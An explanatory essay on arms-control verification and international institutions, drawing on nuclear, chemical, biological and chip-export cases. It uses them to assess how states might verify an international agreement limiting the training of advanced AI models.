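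Controls on a rival may also make a joint agreement harder to reach. The Nuclear Suppliers Group began with the United States and the Soviet Union working together to restrain third countries. The chip controls target China, whose cooperation the United States would need for any long pause in AI. Gheorghe finds that supplier cartels weaken when rivalry between great powers is intense, which suggests that these controls may be hard to sustain. Once China can export good AI chips, no supplier group will be able to hold outsiders back without it. Years of American restrictions may have made China less willing to join such a group, and Salib argues that it will reject permanent second place.

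The evidence so far does not show that controls make talks impossible. The United States announced its November 2026 rule in the week Trump was due to visit China, and American officials prepared for retaliation, according to Hindustan Times' *US tightens AI chip export restrictions ahead of Trump's visit to China* (2026). The presidents still discussed AI. Trump said afterwards that they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" (Catherine Thorbecke, *The AI arms race has a new front*, 2026). Nobody can observe what China would have offered without the rule.

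The United States could offer to relax its export controls in return for limits on AI that both countries accept. That would give China a reason to agree, and a deal would be easier to reach while China still needs foreign chips and machines. But chips keep working for years after delivery, so the United States could not fully reverse the concession if the deal failed.

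## Verification and the risk of revealing too much

A government that gives up chips or halts a project in return for a promise will want to know whether the other side is keeping its word. Sometimes it can find out alone, with satellites, spies and intercepted messages. Otherwise it needs the other side to cooperate, usually by letting inspectors in. Inspectors looking for a secret weapon may also learn where a country's defences are weak. Coe and Vaynman argue that this is the main reason states so rarely agree to limit their arms.

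In their theory, a deal has to meet two requirements. Each side must see enough of what the other is doing to deter cheating, but not so much that it would do better to break the deal and exploit what it has learned. If no level of openness meets both requirements, the states will not reach a deal, even if both would gain from one.

### When a deal can work without inspections

Coe and Vaynman model one state that might secretly arm and another that watches it. The watching state offers better terms in return for restraint and withdraws them if it detects cheating. A deal without inspections is possible if, and only if:

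δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ −k + δλ[W − V]

| Symbol | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| δ | Value today of a benefit worth 1 in the next period | 0.9 |
| λ | Chance that one period of secret arming succeeds | 0.1 |
| τ | Chance of detecting an attempt that has not succeeded | 0.1 or 0.3 |
| S | What the two states together gain from having a deal | 1 |
| k | Cost of one period of arming | 0.02 |
| W − V | What the cheat can expect with the new arms (W), minus what it can expect if the deal collapses before it has them (V) | 3 |

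The right side of the condition is the temptation to cheat. In the example it is 0.9 × 0.1 × 3 − 0.02, or 0.25. The left side is the largest reward the watching state could offer for restraint, multiplied by the chance that a state would lose it by cheating. The cheating state loses the reward if the watching state notices either a failed attempt or the new arms themselves.

If τ is 0.1, the left side is 0.171, so the state will cheat and no deal is possible. If τ is 0.3, the left side is 0.333 and a deal can hold. The threshold is about 0.20, or a one-in-five chance of detection. This risk accumulates because a cheat usually has to keep trying. At the threshold, a state that persisted until it either succeeded or got caught would have only a 36 percent chance of succeeding first.

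The threshold is sensitive to the other numbers. Doubling λ to 0.2 raises it to about 0.47, and doubling the advantage from the new arms raises it to about 0.53. Doubling the gain from the deal lowers it to about 0.04. This helps explain why some limits are easier to check than others. A state with a hundred nuclear weapons gains less from secretly building another than a state with none gains from secretly building its first, so a limit of a hundred needs less monitoring than a complete ban.

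### What inspections add and what they cost

Inspections raise τ. Coe and Vaynman show that if inspectors learned only whether a state was arming, enough inspection would always make a deal possible, however strong the temptation to cheat. The watching state could respond to cheating as quickly as to open arming, so it would risk nothing by trying a deal. This result assumes that λ is small, meaning that cheating is unlikely to succeed before the other side can react.

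In practice, inspectors learn more than whether a state is complying, and the extra information can make conflict more attractive to the state that receives it. If it raises the value of conflict by 0.4 in the example, that state needs 0.4 more from the deal to keep its word, which leaves only 0.6 to reward the other side. The required chance of detection then doubles to about 0.40. If the value of conflict rises by 0.8, only 0.2 is left, and even certain detection is not enough to deter cheating.

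The inspected state can also expel the inspectors and arm openly, so the deal has to offer it more than it could get that way. A state may therefore refuse inspections even if it has no forbidden weapons.

### Iraq, the interwar powers and the Cold War

Coe and Vaynman test the theory on three periods of arms competition, which together account for almost 40 percent of the world's military spending over the past two centuries.

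After the 1991 Gulf War, UN inspectors searched Iraq for nuclear, chemical and biological weapons. Iraq planned to resume its weapons programmes once sanctions ended. It had suspended them by 1996, but it still obstructed inspections, mostly at Saddam Hussein's palaces and sites belonging to the Special Security Office. Inspectors had good reasons to visit both, because the palaces were large enough to hide weapons work and the office was responsible for concealing the programmes. But Saddam lived in the palaces, the same office ran his personal security, and the United States was trying to overthrow him. The CIA had infiltrated earlier inspection teams and reportedly used their visits to coordinate with people plotting a coup.

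In captured recordings, Saddam and senior officials discuss whether the inspectors' latest request would endanger the regime. These private conversations are good evidence that fear for the regime's survival motivated much of Iraq's obstruction. American officials mostly took the obstruction as a sign of hidden weapons, and the United States invaded in 2003. Coe and Vaynman conclude that without this fear, Iraq would have accepted full inspections and avoided the war. That is harder to establish, because the United States was already trying to overthrow Saddam and might have found another reason to continue.

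Between the world wars, the great powers limited battleships, which they could count without inspectors, but not armies or air forces. Factories making civilian aircraft could soon switch to bombers, and countries with conscription could expand their armies quickly, so checking limits on either would have required inspections. The powers knew inspections could work, because Allied inspectors had enforced limits on Germany's forces after the First World War. But British ministers feared that inspections would show France how dangerously low Britain's stocks of war material had fallen, and that France would then stop believing Britain's promise to help defend it against Germany. American officials worried that Japanese inspectors would learn too much about the defences of the Philippines.

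The Cold War provides better evidence because it includes pairs of similar negotiations with different results. In 1964 the United States proposed to freeze the number of missiles on both sides and check the freeze with inspections. The Soviet Union refused, and American officials privately doubted that they could accept Soviet inspectors in American missile factories. In 1972 the two countries signed SALT I, which limited missile silos and submarines. American satellites could count these by then, so the United States had stopped asking for inspections. The comparison is imperfect because a freeze in 1964 would have left the Soviet Union with fewer weapons than the United States.

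The INF Treaty of 1987 eliminated American and Soviet land-based intermediate-range missiles. Satellites had trouble tracking these missiles because their mobile launchers could move at night. The United States at first demanded inspections "anytime, anywhere", then realized that Soviet inspectors would have the same right in America. People joked that the inspectors could demand to see the factory that made Froot Loops cereal. The CIA even recommended no inspections at all.

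Coe and Vaynman describe in an appendix how a scanner at the gate of one Soviet factory helped solve the problem. The factory had produced the banned SS-20 and still made the SS-25, which the treaty allowed. The two missiles had the same first stage but different second stages. The scanner used a kind of X-ray to measure the second stage through the closed canister, so inspectors could recognise a banned missile without learning much about the permitted ones. The Soviets later complained that some images were several centimetres larger than agreed.

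Soviet leaders had also changed their minds about secrecy. They came to suspect that their generals opposed inspections mainly to hide incompetence. In 1986 the head of the General Staff objected that inspectors in Europe would see the "shame" of disorganised Soviet divisions, and the political members of the Politburo outvoted him. Egel and Vaynman (2021), in *Reconsidering Arms Control Orthodoxy*, use such cases to argue that governments can change their minds about how much secrecy they need, sometimes within a few years.

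Uncertainty about a rival may also make inspections more acceptable. A government that is unsure whether its rival will cheat may think a deal worth trying, but only with close monitoring. If it were sure the rival would cheat, it would see no point in a deal, and if it were sure the rival would comply, it would have little reason to accept inspections. Vaynman's *Enemies in Agreement* suggests that uncertainty had this effect on the INF Treaty, when American officials disagreed about whether the Soviet Union's new leaders really wanted to cooperate.

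If the trade-off depends so much on what governments believe, researchers can easily explain a failed negotiation afterwards by saying that the governments must have feared exposure. The theory is most convincing where private documents show this fear, as they do for Britain and Iraq.

### Distinguishability and integration

In *Dual Use Deception*, Vaynman and Volpe (2023) try to predict which technologies will be hard to check, based on two features. Distinguishability is how easily an observer can tell military from civilian uses. It depends on what the technology looks like, how people develop and deploy it, and how fast they can convert it from one use to the other. Integration is how widely armed forces and the civilian economy use the technology. Inspectors are more likely to learn about other weapons or commercial secrets when the technology is widely used.

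Vaynman and Volpe apply this scheme to 24 military technologies. Some changed so much that they count more than once, which makes 29 episodes.

| | Few uses | Many uses |
|---|---|---|
| **Military use is easy to distinguish** | Fewest obstacles (2 episodes), such as long-range rockets since 1970 | Limited inspections or none (16 episodes), such as warships and aircraft |
| **Military use is hard to distinguish** | Narrow limits, often with close inspection (6 episodes), such as nuclear technology | The "dead zone" (5 episodes), such as cyber weapons and drones |

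In the dead zone, states need close inspections to detect cheating but cannot safely allow them. Vaynman and Volpe find only one agreement there, the Biological Weapons Convention, which has no formal verification system. Civilian and military nuclear technology are also hard to tell apart, since the same plant can enrich uranium for reactors or bombs. But inspectors at a nuclear plant learn little about the rest of a country's military. In 1967 West German officials worried that international inspectors might steal industrial secrets for the Soviet Union, but they raised no wider military objection.

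A technology can become easier or harder to limit over time. Long-range rockets always had few uses, so they were never in the dead zone, but in the early 1960s the Soviet space programme and military used the same boosters and launch sites. By about 1970 the military was putting its missiles in hardened silos, while space rockets had grown larger and still took off from well-known centres. Vaynman and Volpe think this change contributed to SALT I independently of better satellites. An American intelligence assessment from 1971 supports their view, because it attributes the growing difference to the rockets and launch sites themselves.

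Space technology moved from the easiest category into the dead zone. In the early 1960s satellites did only a few jobs, and American intelligence could usually tell what each Soviet satellite was for. By the 1980s both armies and companies relied on satellites, and a spacecraft that could dock with one to repair it could also sabotage it. The superpowers discussed a ban on anti-satellite weapons in three rounds of talks between 1978 and 1989, all of which failed. Soviet negotiators wanted the ban to cover the American Space Shuttle, which the United States considered a civilian vehicle. The United States thought a ban would need inspections but would not accept the risk of exposing its own spacecraft.

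Five episodes are too few to show that agreement in the dead zone is impossible. Vaynman and Volpe also had to classify each technology themselves, knowing how the negotiations had turned out. Comparing rockets with space technology is still helpful, because the same two governments reached an agreement on one but not the other at about the same time.

### Whether AI is in the dead zone

Vaynman and Volpe place AI in the dead zone and expect efforts to control it to face insurmountable problems. An AI model that finds flaws in software can help a company fix them or help an army attack a rival's network. Inspectors might have to study the system itself to tell the two uses apart. Such an inspection could reveal a great deal, because armed forces and businesses will use similar systems for many purposes. Vaynman and Volpe suggest limiting harmful actions instead of capabilities, although governments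 could then respond only after the damage was done.

This is a strong argument against trying to verify a ban on military AI alone, but it applies less well to a limit on training the most capable models for any purpose. Inspectors would only have to determine whether anyone was training a model above the limit, not whether the model was military. Training the most capable models has needed large numbers of specialised chips, which inspectors can count. An agreement based on chips would make verifying AI more like verifying warships, which have many uses but are relatively easy to recognise.

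Such a limit gives up civilian benefits as well. Coe and Vaynman point out that the interwar powers could have made armies much easier to monitor by banning all motor vehicles. Nobody was likely to accept that, and governments may be just as reluctant to limit commercial AI.

AI could also move further into the dead zone, as space technology did. Developers may spread training across many smaller sites, and better algorithms reduce the number of chips they need. If armed forces run more of their own work in commercial data centres, inspections there will become riskier. If progress became so rapid that a secret project could leap ahead in a few weeks, λ would be high. Detection would then have to be much more reliable, and the theory would no longer guarantee that enough inspection will deter cheating.

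Vaynman and Volpe's forecast for AI goes beyond the cases they studied, because their data exclude technologies that only support weapons, such as microprocessors. Much of AI's military value lies in this kind of support. The exclusion gives little reason for optimism about limiting AI, since they know of no international agreements that limit the excluded technologies. But they think states had little to gain from such agreements, and governments may come to see more to gain from limiting AI.

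How well states can verify an agreement depends heavily on what it limits. They could probably verify a limit on large concentrations of chips without revealing their most valuable secrets. A limit on research into algorithms would be much harder to check, because researchers can work in small groups and inspectors would need to see the ideas.

### Checks on AI development

Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, examine how the United States and China might check such a deal. They assume that a cheating government would have plenty of money and expertise. The main methods, with their assessment of how ready each was in late 2024, are:

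| Check | How it would work | Readiness |
|---|---|---|
| Chip register | Governments declare their chips, and inspectors count them and install cameras | Possible at once, given access to data centres |
| Location checks | Servers estimate where a chip is from how quickly it replies | Needs better protection against tampering |
| Records of chip use | Operators record each chip's work, and inspectors rerun a sample | Needs a data centre that both sides trust |
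| Power and network monitoring | Equipment outside the chips measures electricity use and data traffic | Measurement is possible, but a state could disguise training as other work |
| Limits on connections | Slow links stop separate groups of chips from training a model together | Probably needs only small changes to existing technology |
| Secure processors | A sealed device beside each chip records or restricts what it does | One version might take under two years to design and test |
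| Interviews and whistleblowers | Employees report violations | Strong precedents from other agreements |

Limits on connections are promising because checking them reveals little. Scher and Thiergart give the example of 128 chips with fast links to one another but a slow link to the outside. The slow link can carry text to and from users, but not the much larger flow of data needed to train a model with other groups of chips. Inspectors could check the cables without seeing the model.

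Governments might also want to test each other's models without copying them. Some Nvidia chips can already run a test that both sides have approved while keeping the model and the test data private. Scher and Thiergart doubt that this protection would withstand a determined government. They also note that tests of AI systems are still at an early stage, so even a secure test might not measure what governments most need to know.

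Scher and Thiergart prefer tracking chips to searching for secret data centres, because a cheating state could spread training over many sites, some with perhaps only 5,000 chips each. But tracking depends on an accurate initial count, and governments have already lost track of many chips, including the large number smuggled into China.

Most of these methods needed years of research when Scher and Thiergart wrote. They remained hopeful because physical access can often make up for missing technology. However, the methods available soonest tend to require the most access, while those that would best protect secrets need more work. The INF scanner shows why governments might start that work before they have a deal. In late 1983, the Pentagon asked Sandia National Laboratory, a US government research centre, for ways to monitor factory gates. Talks had broken down by then, and the two countries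 did not sign the treaty until four years later.

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* includes a simple fallback for when verification technology is not ready. If inspectors cannot establish what a group of chips is doing, the operator must switch the chips off, and inspectors check that they stay off. Idle chips reveal no algorithms, but their owner loses the use of expensive equipment. A government might therefore accept the rule for a few sites and refuse it for most of its industry.

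### New START

The New START treaty between the United States and Russia had a well-designed inspection system. The treaty limited each country to 1,550 deployed long-range nuclear warheads and gave each the right to 18 inspections a year. Inspectors could count the warheads on a missile, while covers hid the warheads' design. The system worked for nine years after the treaty took effect in 2011.

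New START inspections stopped in March 2020 because of the COVID-19 pandemic and had not resumed when Russia invaded Ukraine. In the November 2022 podcast *New New START or New Finish?*, Lewis and Stein asked how inspections could take place during a conventional war. Russia suspended its participation in the treaty in February 2023, though it said it would respect the limits. The United States and Russia had already used the one extension the treaty allowed, and it expired in February 2026.

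According to the Arms Control Association's *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026), President Trump did not try to negotiate a replacement for New START before it expired, and he turned down President Putin's offer to keep to the main limits while they worked on one. Lewis and Stein (2026), in *(Just Like) New START is Over*, mention a reported handshake deal to do nothing drastic for six months.

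Better inspections would not have resolved the disagreement over which countries the next treaty should include. Trump wanted to include China, but Associated Press' *Trump, Xi and Putin hold rare 3-way talks on nuclear risks* (2026) notes that China has less reason to accept limits. China has more than 600 warheads, while the United States and Russia are each thought to have more than 5,000. An American government worried about China may see less value in a treaty that limits only Russia. In the worked example, a deal cannot be sustained if the joint gain S falls below about 0.28, even if detection is certain.

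Cheating does not always end an agreement. The Soviet Union broke the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty by building a large radar at Krasnoyarsk, but the treaty survived because both Moscow and Washington still wanted limits. Egel and Vaynman point out that the two countries also negotiated the INF Treaty while that violation was unresolved.

Trump, Putin and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026 and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. Their joint statement set out no steps towards limiting arsenals, according to the Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026). By early December, none of the three had begun negotiations on a new treaty.

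## What an international organisation adds to an agreement

A bargain settles what each state gives up and gets in return. An international organisation helps states carry out a bargain, but either can exist without the other. The Washington Naval Treaty had no organisation, and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) opened in 1957, thirteen years before the Non-Proliferation Treaty came into force. Rosenthal and Stern explain, in a chapter excerpted by BlueDot Impact, that in the agency's early years its inspectors checked only particular plants and materials, often because a supplier had made inspections a condition of sale. The agency could not check all the nuclear material in a country until states had agreed which of them would go without nuclear weapons.

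An organisation can also stall when its members cannot agree. The Conference on Disarmament, a permanent negotiating forum in Geneva, has not produced a treaty since 1996.

### What a standing body can do

Once states have a bargain, an organisation can do several jobs that they cannot simply write into a treaty.

| Job | Example | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| Inspect as a third party | IAEA inspectors measure nuclear material at plants that a rival's own inspectors might never get to enter | A government can refuse entry |
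| Pool information | The test-ban organisation in Vienna collects data from about 300 stations that detect nuclear explosions | Members still decide how to respond |
| Set and update technical rules | In 2019 members of the Chemical Weapons Convention added the Novichok nerve agents to its control lists | Members have to agree on the change |
| Distribute benefits | The IAEA helps poorer members use radiation to treat cancer | Richer members decide how much to pay |
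| Settle disputes | World Trade Organization panels rule on trade complaints | The United States has blocked appointments to the appeals body, which has heard no cases since 2019 |
| Outlast governments | Chemical weapons inspectors watched the United States destroy its stockpile under five presidents | A new government can still withdraw |
| Own or run dangerous facilities | The IAEA owns a reserve of reactor fuel in Kazakhstan | The host could seize it |

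The political scientists Kenneth Abbott and Duncan Snidal argue in *Why States Act Through Formal International Organizations* (1998) that these organisations are useful because they are centralised and independent. Centralisation saves effort because a single inspectorate can check every member, so the members do not all have to watch one another. Independence makes findings more believable. Many governments would discount an American accusation against Iran, but would take it more seriously if it came from staff who answer to all the members.

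Independent inspectors can also report whether a state is complying without passing on everything they saw, which eases the trade-off between detecting cheating and exposing the state's defences. This works only if the inspectors keep secrets, and the CIA's infiltration of UN teams in Iraq gave governments a reason to doubt that they will.

### Whether organisations have an effect of their own

In *The False Promise of International Institutions* (1994), John Mearsheimer argues that institutions basically reflect the distribution of power. In his view, strong states design them to suit themselves and ignore them when they become inconvenient, so an organisation has little influence beyond that of its most powerful members.

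Robert Keohane's *After Hegemony* (1984) also starts from the assumptions that states are selfish and that powerful ones usually create the institutions, but it reaches a different conclusion. Selfish states often fail to make deals that would benefit all of them, because bargaining takes time and effort and they know too little about one another. An institution reduces both problems, so states may keep it going even after the power that founded it has declined.

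Both theories usually predict that powerful states will set up organisations they like and mostly follow the rules. The best way to tell the theories apart would be to compare similar states with similar interests under different rules. If Mearsheimer is right, the states should behave in much the same way. Another test is what happens when inspectors reach a conclusion that a powerful member dislikes. Neither test is conclusive, because states choose the rules and may choose weak ones where they intend to cheat.

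### The Baruch Plan

In 1946 the United States, then the only country with nuclear weapons, proposed putting the most dangerous parts of the technology under international ownership. A committee led by Dean Acheson, a senior State Department official, and David Lilienthal, who ran a large public power company, drafted the scheme. A new UN Atomic Development Authority would own the world's uranium mines and the plants that made bomb material. It would also carry out research, including weapons research, and would license, inspect and supply fuel to national power stations.

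The committee chose ownership because it did not think inspections would be enough. Inspectors at a national enrichment plant must judge whether anybody is diverting material, and they may be wrong. If only the Authority may have such a plant, any national one is a violation, whatever its purpose. The committee also wanted to spread the Authority's plants across several countries, so that if one country seized the plants on its territory, the others would still have plants on theirs.

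The proposal got further than such a radical idea normally would. Zaidi and Dafoe, in another paper excerpted by BlueDot Impact, attribute this to fear of the bomb, the recent experience of a terrible war, and the support of newly famous atomic scientists.

Bernard Baruch, a financier, presented the plan to the United Nations in June 1946 and added a condition that the five permanent members of the Security Council could not use their veto to protect a violator from punishment. Acheson and Lilienthal thought the condition was unnecessary, because if a great power seized the plants, the others would have to respond whatever the voting rules were. The Soviet Union, which was usually outvoted at the UN, refused to give up its veto.

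The United States and the Soviet Union also disagreed about who should move first. The United States wanted to keep its bombs until the control system was working, while the Soviet Union wanted a ban first, with existing bombs destroyed within months, and controls later. In December 1946 the UN's atomic energy commission approved the American plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but the plan could not take effect without Soviet consent. The Soviet Union tested its own bomb in August 1949.

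*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews several explanations for the plan's failure. Zaidi and Dafoe blame growing Cold War tension, concerns about sovereignty, excessive secrecy and domestic politics. Boudreaux and colleagues emphasise that the Soviet Union saw the plan as an attempt to make American dominance permanent. The Soviet view was reasonable even without hindsight, because if everything had gone as promised, American scientists would still have known how to build a bomb and Soviet scientists would not.

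The veto probably mattered less than it seemed at the time. Stalin had ordered a full-scale bomb programme in August 1945 and was unlikely to stop it in return for a promise. Mearsheimer's theory fits this case well, because no design for the Authority could have made up for the lack of a bargain. But nobody has tried international ownership of a weapons technology, so the case provides little evidence of how well it would work between states that wanted a deal.

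### How the IAEA checks nuclear material

The Non-Proliferation Treaty was a less ambitious bargain. Five states could keep their nuclear weapons for the time being but promised to pursue disarmament. The other members agreed to go without nuclear weapons and accept inspections. According to Hatz, Boudreaux and colleagues think the treaty became possible only once the superpowers were vulnerable to each other and both wanted to stop the weapons from spreading.

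The IAEA's checks on a member without nuclear weapons, known as safeguards, work as follows.

1. The government declares its nuclear material and gives the agency the designs of the plants that handle it.
2. Plant operators keep accounts of what comes in, what goes out and what is in stock, and the government sends these to the agency.
3. Inspectors compare the accounts with what they find by counting items, weighing them, measuring radiation and taking samples.
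4. Cameras and seals show whether anybody has moved material between visits.
5. Analysts in Vienna judge whether all of the material is still in peaceful use. If there is a serious problem, the agency's board of 35 governments can report the country to the UN Security Council.

How soon the agency aims to detect missing uranium depends on how quickly a state could make a bomb from it. For highly enriched uranium, the agency aims to detect the loss of 25 kilograms of uranium-235 within about a month. For the low-enriched uranium used in most power stations, it allows about a year.

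The agency does this cheaply. In recent years its regular budget for safeguards has been around €150 million, which covers about 1,300 facilities and other locations. The agency has about 2,500 staff, fewer than 300 of them inspectors.

Before 1991, the main weakness of inspections was that inspectors mostly checked what governments had declared. They regularly visited Iraq's nuclear centre at Tuwaitha and found the declared material in order, while scientists in other buildings on the site worked on a secret enrichment programme. Inspectors discovered the programme's full size only after Iraq lost the Gulf War and had to let them search more widely.

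The agency then began using satellite images and intelligence from governments. It also swabbed surfaces for tiny particles left by enrichment or plutonium work. The Additional Protocol, a 1997 agreement, requires participating governments to declare more of their activities and lets inspectors visit more places at short notice. Joining is voluntary, but more than 140 states have brought it into force.

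Samples that the International Atomic Energy Agency took in North Korea in 1992 indicated that the government had separated plutonium more often than it admitted. The agency asked to inspect two more sites. North Korea refused, and it later announced its withdrawal from the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003 and tested a nuclear bomb in 2006. The agency had become better at detecting cheating, but it still depended on governments to respond.

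Governments can also ignore the agency when it finds no cheating. In March 2003 its director told the Security Council that inspectors had found no evidence that Iraq had revived its nuclear programme. The finding was correct, but the United States invaded less than two weeks later. The episode supports Keohane's view that independent information is valuable, and Mearsheimer's view that governments decide what to do with it.

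### Inspectors in Iran after the attacks

Iran had applied the Additional Protocol under a 2015 nuclear deal, which the United States left in 2018. Iran stopped applying the protocol in 2021, so the agency was already losing track of parts of the programme. On 12 June 2025 the board found Iran in breach of its safeguards agreement. Iran declared a new enrichment plant at Isfahan the same day, and inspectors planned to visit on 13 June. Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026) recounts that Israel started bombing that morning. The United States later joined the bombing.

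All inspections stopped. By November 2025 inspectors had returned to many of the facilities that the attacks had not damaged, but Iran kept them away from the bombed sites, according to the IAEA (2025). Iran also declared that the agreement it had reached with the IAEA in Cairo in September to resume inspections was void. The war that began in February 2026 brought more attacks on nuclear facilities, according to Al-Monitor's *UN nuclear watchdog chief urges Iran to grant access* (2026).

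The International Atomic Energy Agency estimates that before the 2025 attacks Iran had 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to up to 60 percent. At that level, the uranium would contain about 265 kilograms of the explosive isotope. If Iran enriched it further, that would be enough for ten bombs by the agency's benchmark of 25 kilograms each. The agency and Western governments believe that most of the uranium survived the attacks, according to Dawn's *UN nuclear watchdog report says Iran must allow inspections*. Inspectors should normally check such material every month, but by November 2026 they had been unable to verify it for 17 months. They also did not know exactly where the new Isfahan plant was.

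Associated Press' *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* (2026) reports that Iran told the agency it could not discuss inspections while the US president was threatening to attack its nuclear sites again. Iran also complained about an American reward of up to $20 million for information on its programme, and said the agency must keep what it learned confidential. The agency maintains that Iran cannot suspend its safeguards agreement under any circumstances.

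Iran may be using the threat of attack as an excuse, but the threat is real, and an inspector's report on where uranium is stored would help anyone planning an air strike. Other governments may now worry that cooperating with inspectors will help an attacker without protecting them. The agency cannot remove that worry alone, because it cannot promise that its most powerful member will not attack. Even so, other governments know roughly how much uranium to look for only because inspectors measured it before the war.

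### Whether the Non-Proliferation Treaty reduced proliferation

As a presidential candidate in 1960, John F. Kennedy warned that 10, 15 or 20 nations might have nuclear weapons by the end of 1964. The number of nuclear-armed states has never reached ten at one time. India, Pakistan and Israel built bombs without ever joining the Non-Proliferation Treaty. North Korea is the only state to have joined the treaty, left it and built a bomb.

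States chose whether to join the treaty, so this is weaker evidence for it than it looks. Suppose 10 of 100 states want nuclear weapons and only the other 90 join. No member would build a bomb, even though the treaty had changed nothing. Researchers call this a selection effect, and it is also why high compliance with easy treaties is unimpressive.

In *Do Arms Control Treaties Work?* (2016), Matthew Fuhrmann and Yonatan Lupu compared members of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty with non-members. They tried to adjust for how inclined each state was to make such commitments, which they estimated from its record of joining other treaties. Members were still much less likely to pursue nuclear weapons.

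That is better evidence than a simple comparison, but a government's attitude to other treaties may reveal little about a secret interest in nuclear weapons. Few states have ever pursued them, so a handful of cases can also change the results. Mark Bell's *Examining Explanations for Nuclear Proliferation* (2016) tested many of the factors researchers had proposed and found that most predicted proliferation poorly.

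Comparing members with non-members can also miss some of the treaty's benefits. If a country joins and its neighbour then feels safe enough to give up a weapons programme, the treaty has helped even if the neighbour stays out. The treaty also gave governments and supplier groups rules for deciding whom to reward or punish. The treaty probably reduced proliferation, but, as with export controls, nobody can separate its effect from that of American alliances and sanctions.

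### Chemical weapons and Syria

The Chemical Weapons Convention came into force in 1997, and its inspectorate, the OPCW, has verified the destruction of all the stockpiles its members declared, about 72,000 tonnes. Russia finished in 2017 and the United States in 2023. Both missed the original 2007 deadline and a 2012 extension by years, but inspectors kept checking their work. Without a standing body, each might more easily have used the other's delays as a reason to stop.

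Both countries wanted to get rid of these weapons anyway, so this result is consistent with Mearsheimer's theory. Syria is a harder test. In August 2013 a sarin attack near Damascus killed hundreds of people, and the United States threatened to bomb Syria. Instead, the United States and Russia agreed on a plan for Syria to join the convention and give up its chemical weapons. Syria declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals, and international teams had removed them all by June 2014. Without the American threat, Syria would probably have refused. But the two powers could hardly have carried out the plan so fast during a civil war if the OPCW had not already had trained inspectors and agreed procedures.

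Syria had not declared its entire chemical weapons programme, and its government continued to use chlorine and sarin. UN and OPCW investigators blamed it for several attacks, including one that killed more than 80 people in April 2017. That November, Russia used its Security Council veto to end their mandate.

Russia had no veto in the OPCW, where a two-thirds majority can decide. In June 2018 members voted 82 to 24 to let the organisation identify attackers itself, and its new team later blamed the Syrian air force for further attacks. Russia had the same interests in both organisations but got different results because the voting rules were different. This is about the closest thing in the historical record to a test between the two theories, and it favours Keohane.

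The new powers had a limited effect, however. The OPCW suspended Syria's voting rights in 2021, but Russia continued to protect Syria from harsher consequences. Inspectors got broad access only after rebels overthrew the government in December 2024. The OPCW then said there might be more than 100 sites to examine beyond the 27 the old government had declared.

### Biological weapons without inspectors

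The Soviet Union was one of the three depositary states of the Biological Weapons Convention, and it expanded its own weapons programme around the time the convention came into force. Much of the work took place at Biopreparat, a supposedly civilian organisation. At its height, the whole programme employed tens of thousands of people.

In April 1979 anthrax leaked from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The United States asked for an explanation, and Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. The Biological Weapons Convention had no inspectors to check this claim. In 1992 President Boris Yeltsin admitted that the military was responsible, and American scientists who visited that year found that most of the victims had been downwind of the laboratory.

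An inspectorate could have demanded to visit Sverdlovsk much sooner, and a refusal would at least have given other governments some information. Inspectors might still have missed the rest of the programme. After the Gulf War, UN inspectors in Iraq had far more power than any treaty gives inspectors, yet they needed four years to get Iraq to admit making biological weapons. They succeeded largely by showing that Iraq had imported many tonnes of bacterial growth medium that its hospitals could not have used.

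States spent six years negotiating an inspection system for the Biological Weapons Convention. The United States rejected the draft in 2001, arguing that it would not catch cheats and would put commercial and defence secrets at risk. The convention's support office has only a few staff, while the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) has about 500. The two treaties have many of the same members, but the better record on chemical weapons is hard to attribute to the OPCW alone, because biological weapons are also much easier to hide. That is partly why states never agreed on an inspectorate for them.

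### Depth, membership and consensus

States designing an agreement often have to choose between strict rules and wide membership. Suppose that five states have 100 missiles each, that every member of the agreement must cut the same number, and that the most each state would accept is 50, 40, 40, 30 and 5. If all five have to join, each cuts 5 missiles, for a total of 25. If they leave out the most reluctant state, the others can cut 30 each, for a total of 120. But if the fifth state responds by building 100 more missiles, the net reduction is only 20, and the others may refuse to cut at all.

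Michael Gilligan pointed out in 2004 that this trade-off depends on everyone having to follow the same rule. If each of the five could make the deepest cut it would accept, all of them would join and together they would cut 165. The Non-Proliferation Treaty has almost universal membership partly because it has one rule for the five recognised nuclear powers and another for everyone else. This has caused lasting resentment among countries that think those powers have not kept their promise to disarm. Another option is to start with a few committed states and admit others once they are ready to accept the rules. Downs and colleagues argued in 1998 that this tends to produce deeper agreements than inviting everyone at the start.

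When an organisation decides by consensus, any member can block a decision. This makes joining less risky, but it also lets the least willing member largely determine the outcome. The Non-Proliferation Treaty's members hold a review conference about every five years and try to agree on a final document by consensus. In May 2026 they failed for the third time in a row. The Arms Control Association's *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (2026) reports that an important obstacle was a sentence in the draft saying that Iran could never seek nuclear weapons. American diplomats insisted on keeping it. Iran rejected it and objected that the draft no longer condemned the attacks on its nuclear sites.

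Disputes over the Middle East in 2015 and Ukraine in 2022 had kept the previous two conferences from agreeing on a final document. The conference's president, Do Hung Viet, called a third failure "disastrous". That may be too strong, because members' obligations do not depend on a final document, and inspectors keep working without one. But the third failure means members have not been able to agree on how to strengthen the treaty since 2010.

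### The talks on autonomous weapons

Autonomous weapons can select and attack targets without a person making the decision. States have discussed them since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, whose 128 parties decide by consensus. Earlier agreements under the convention include the ban on blinding lasers.

Before a review conference in November 2026, Austria, Brazil and five other countries proposed negotiations on a binding treaty on autonomous weapons. Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that the campaign group Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported such a treaty or were open to negotiating one. The United States preferred voluntary rules, and Russia argued that existing humanitarian law was enough. *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate ‘killer robots’ by 2028* (Farge, 2026) reports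 that Israel was also opposed.

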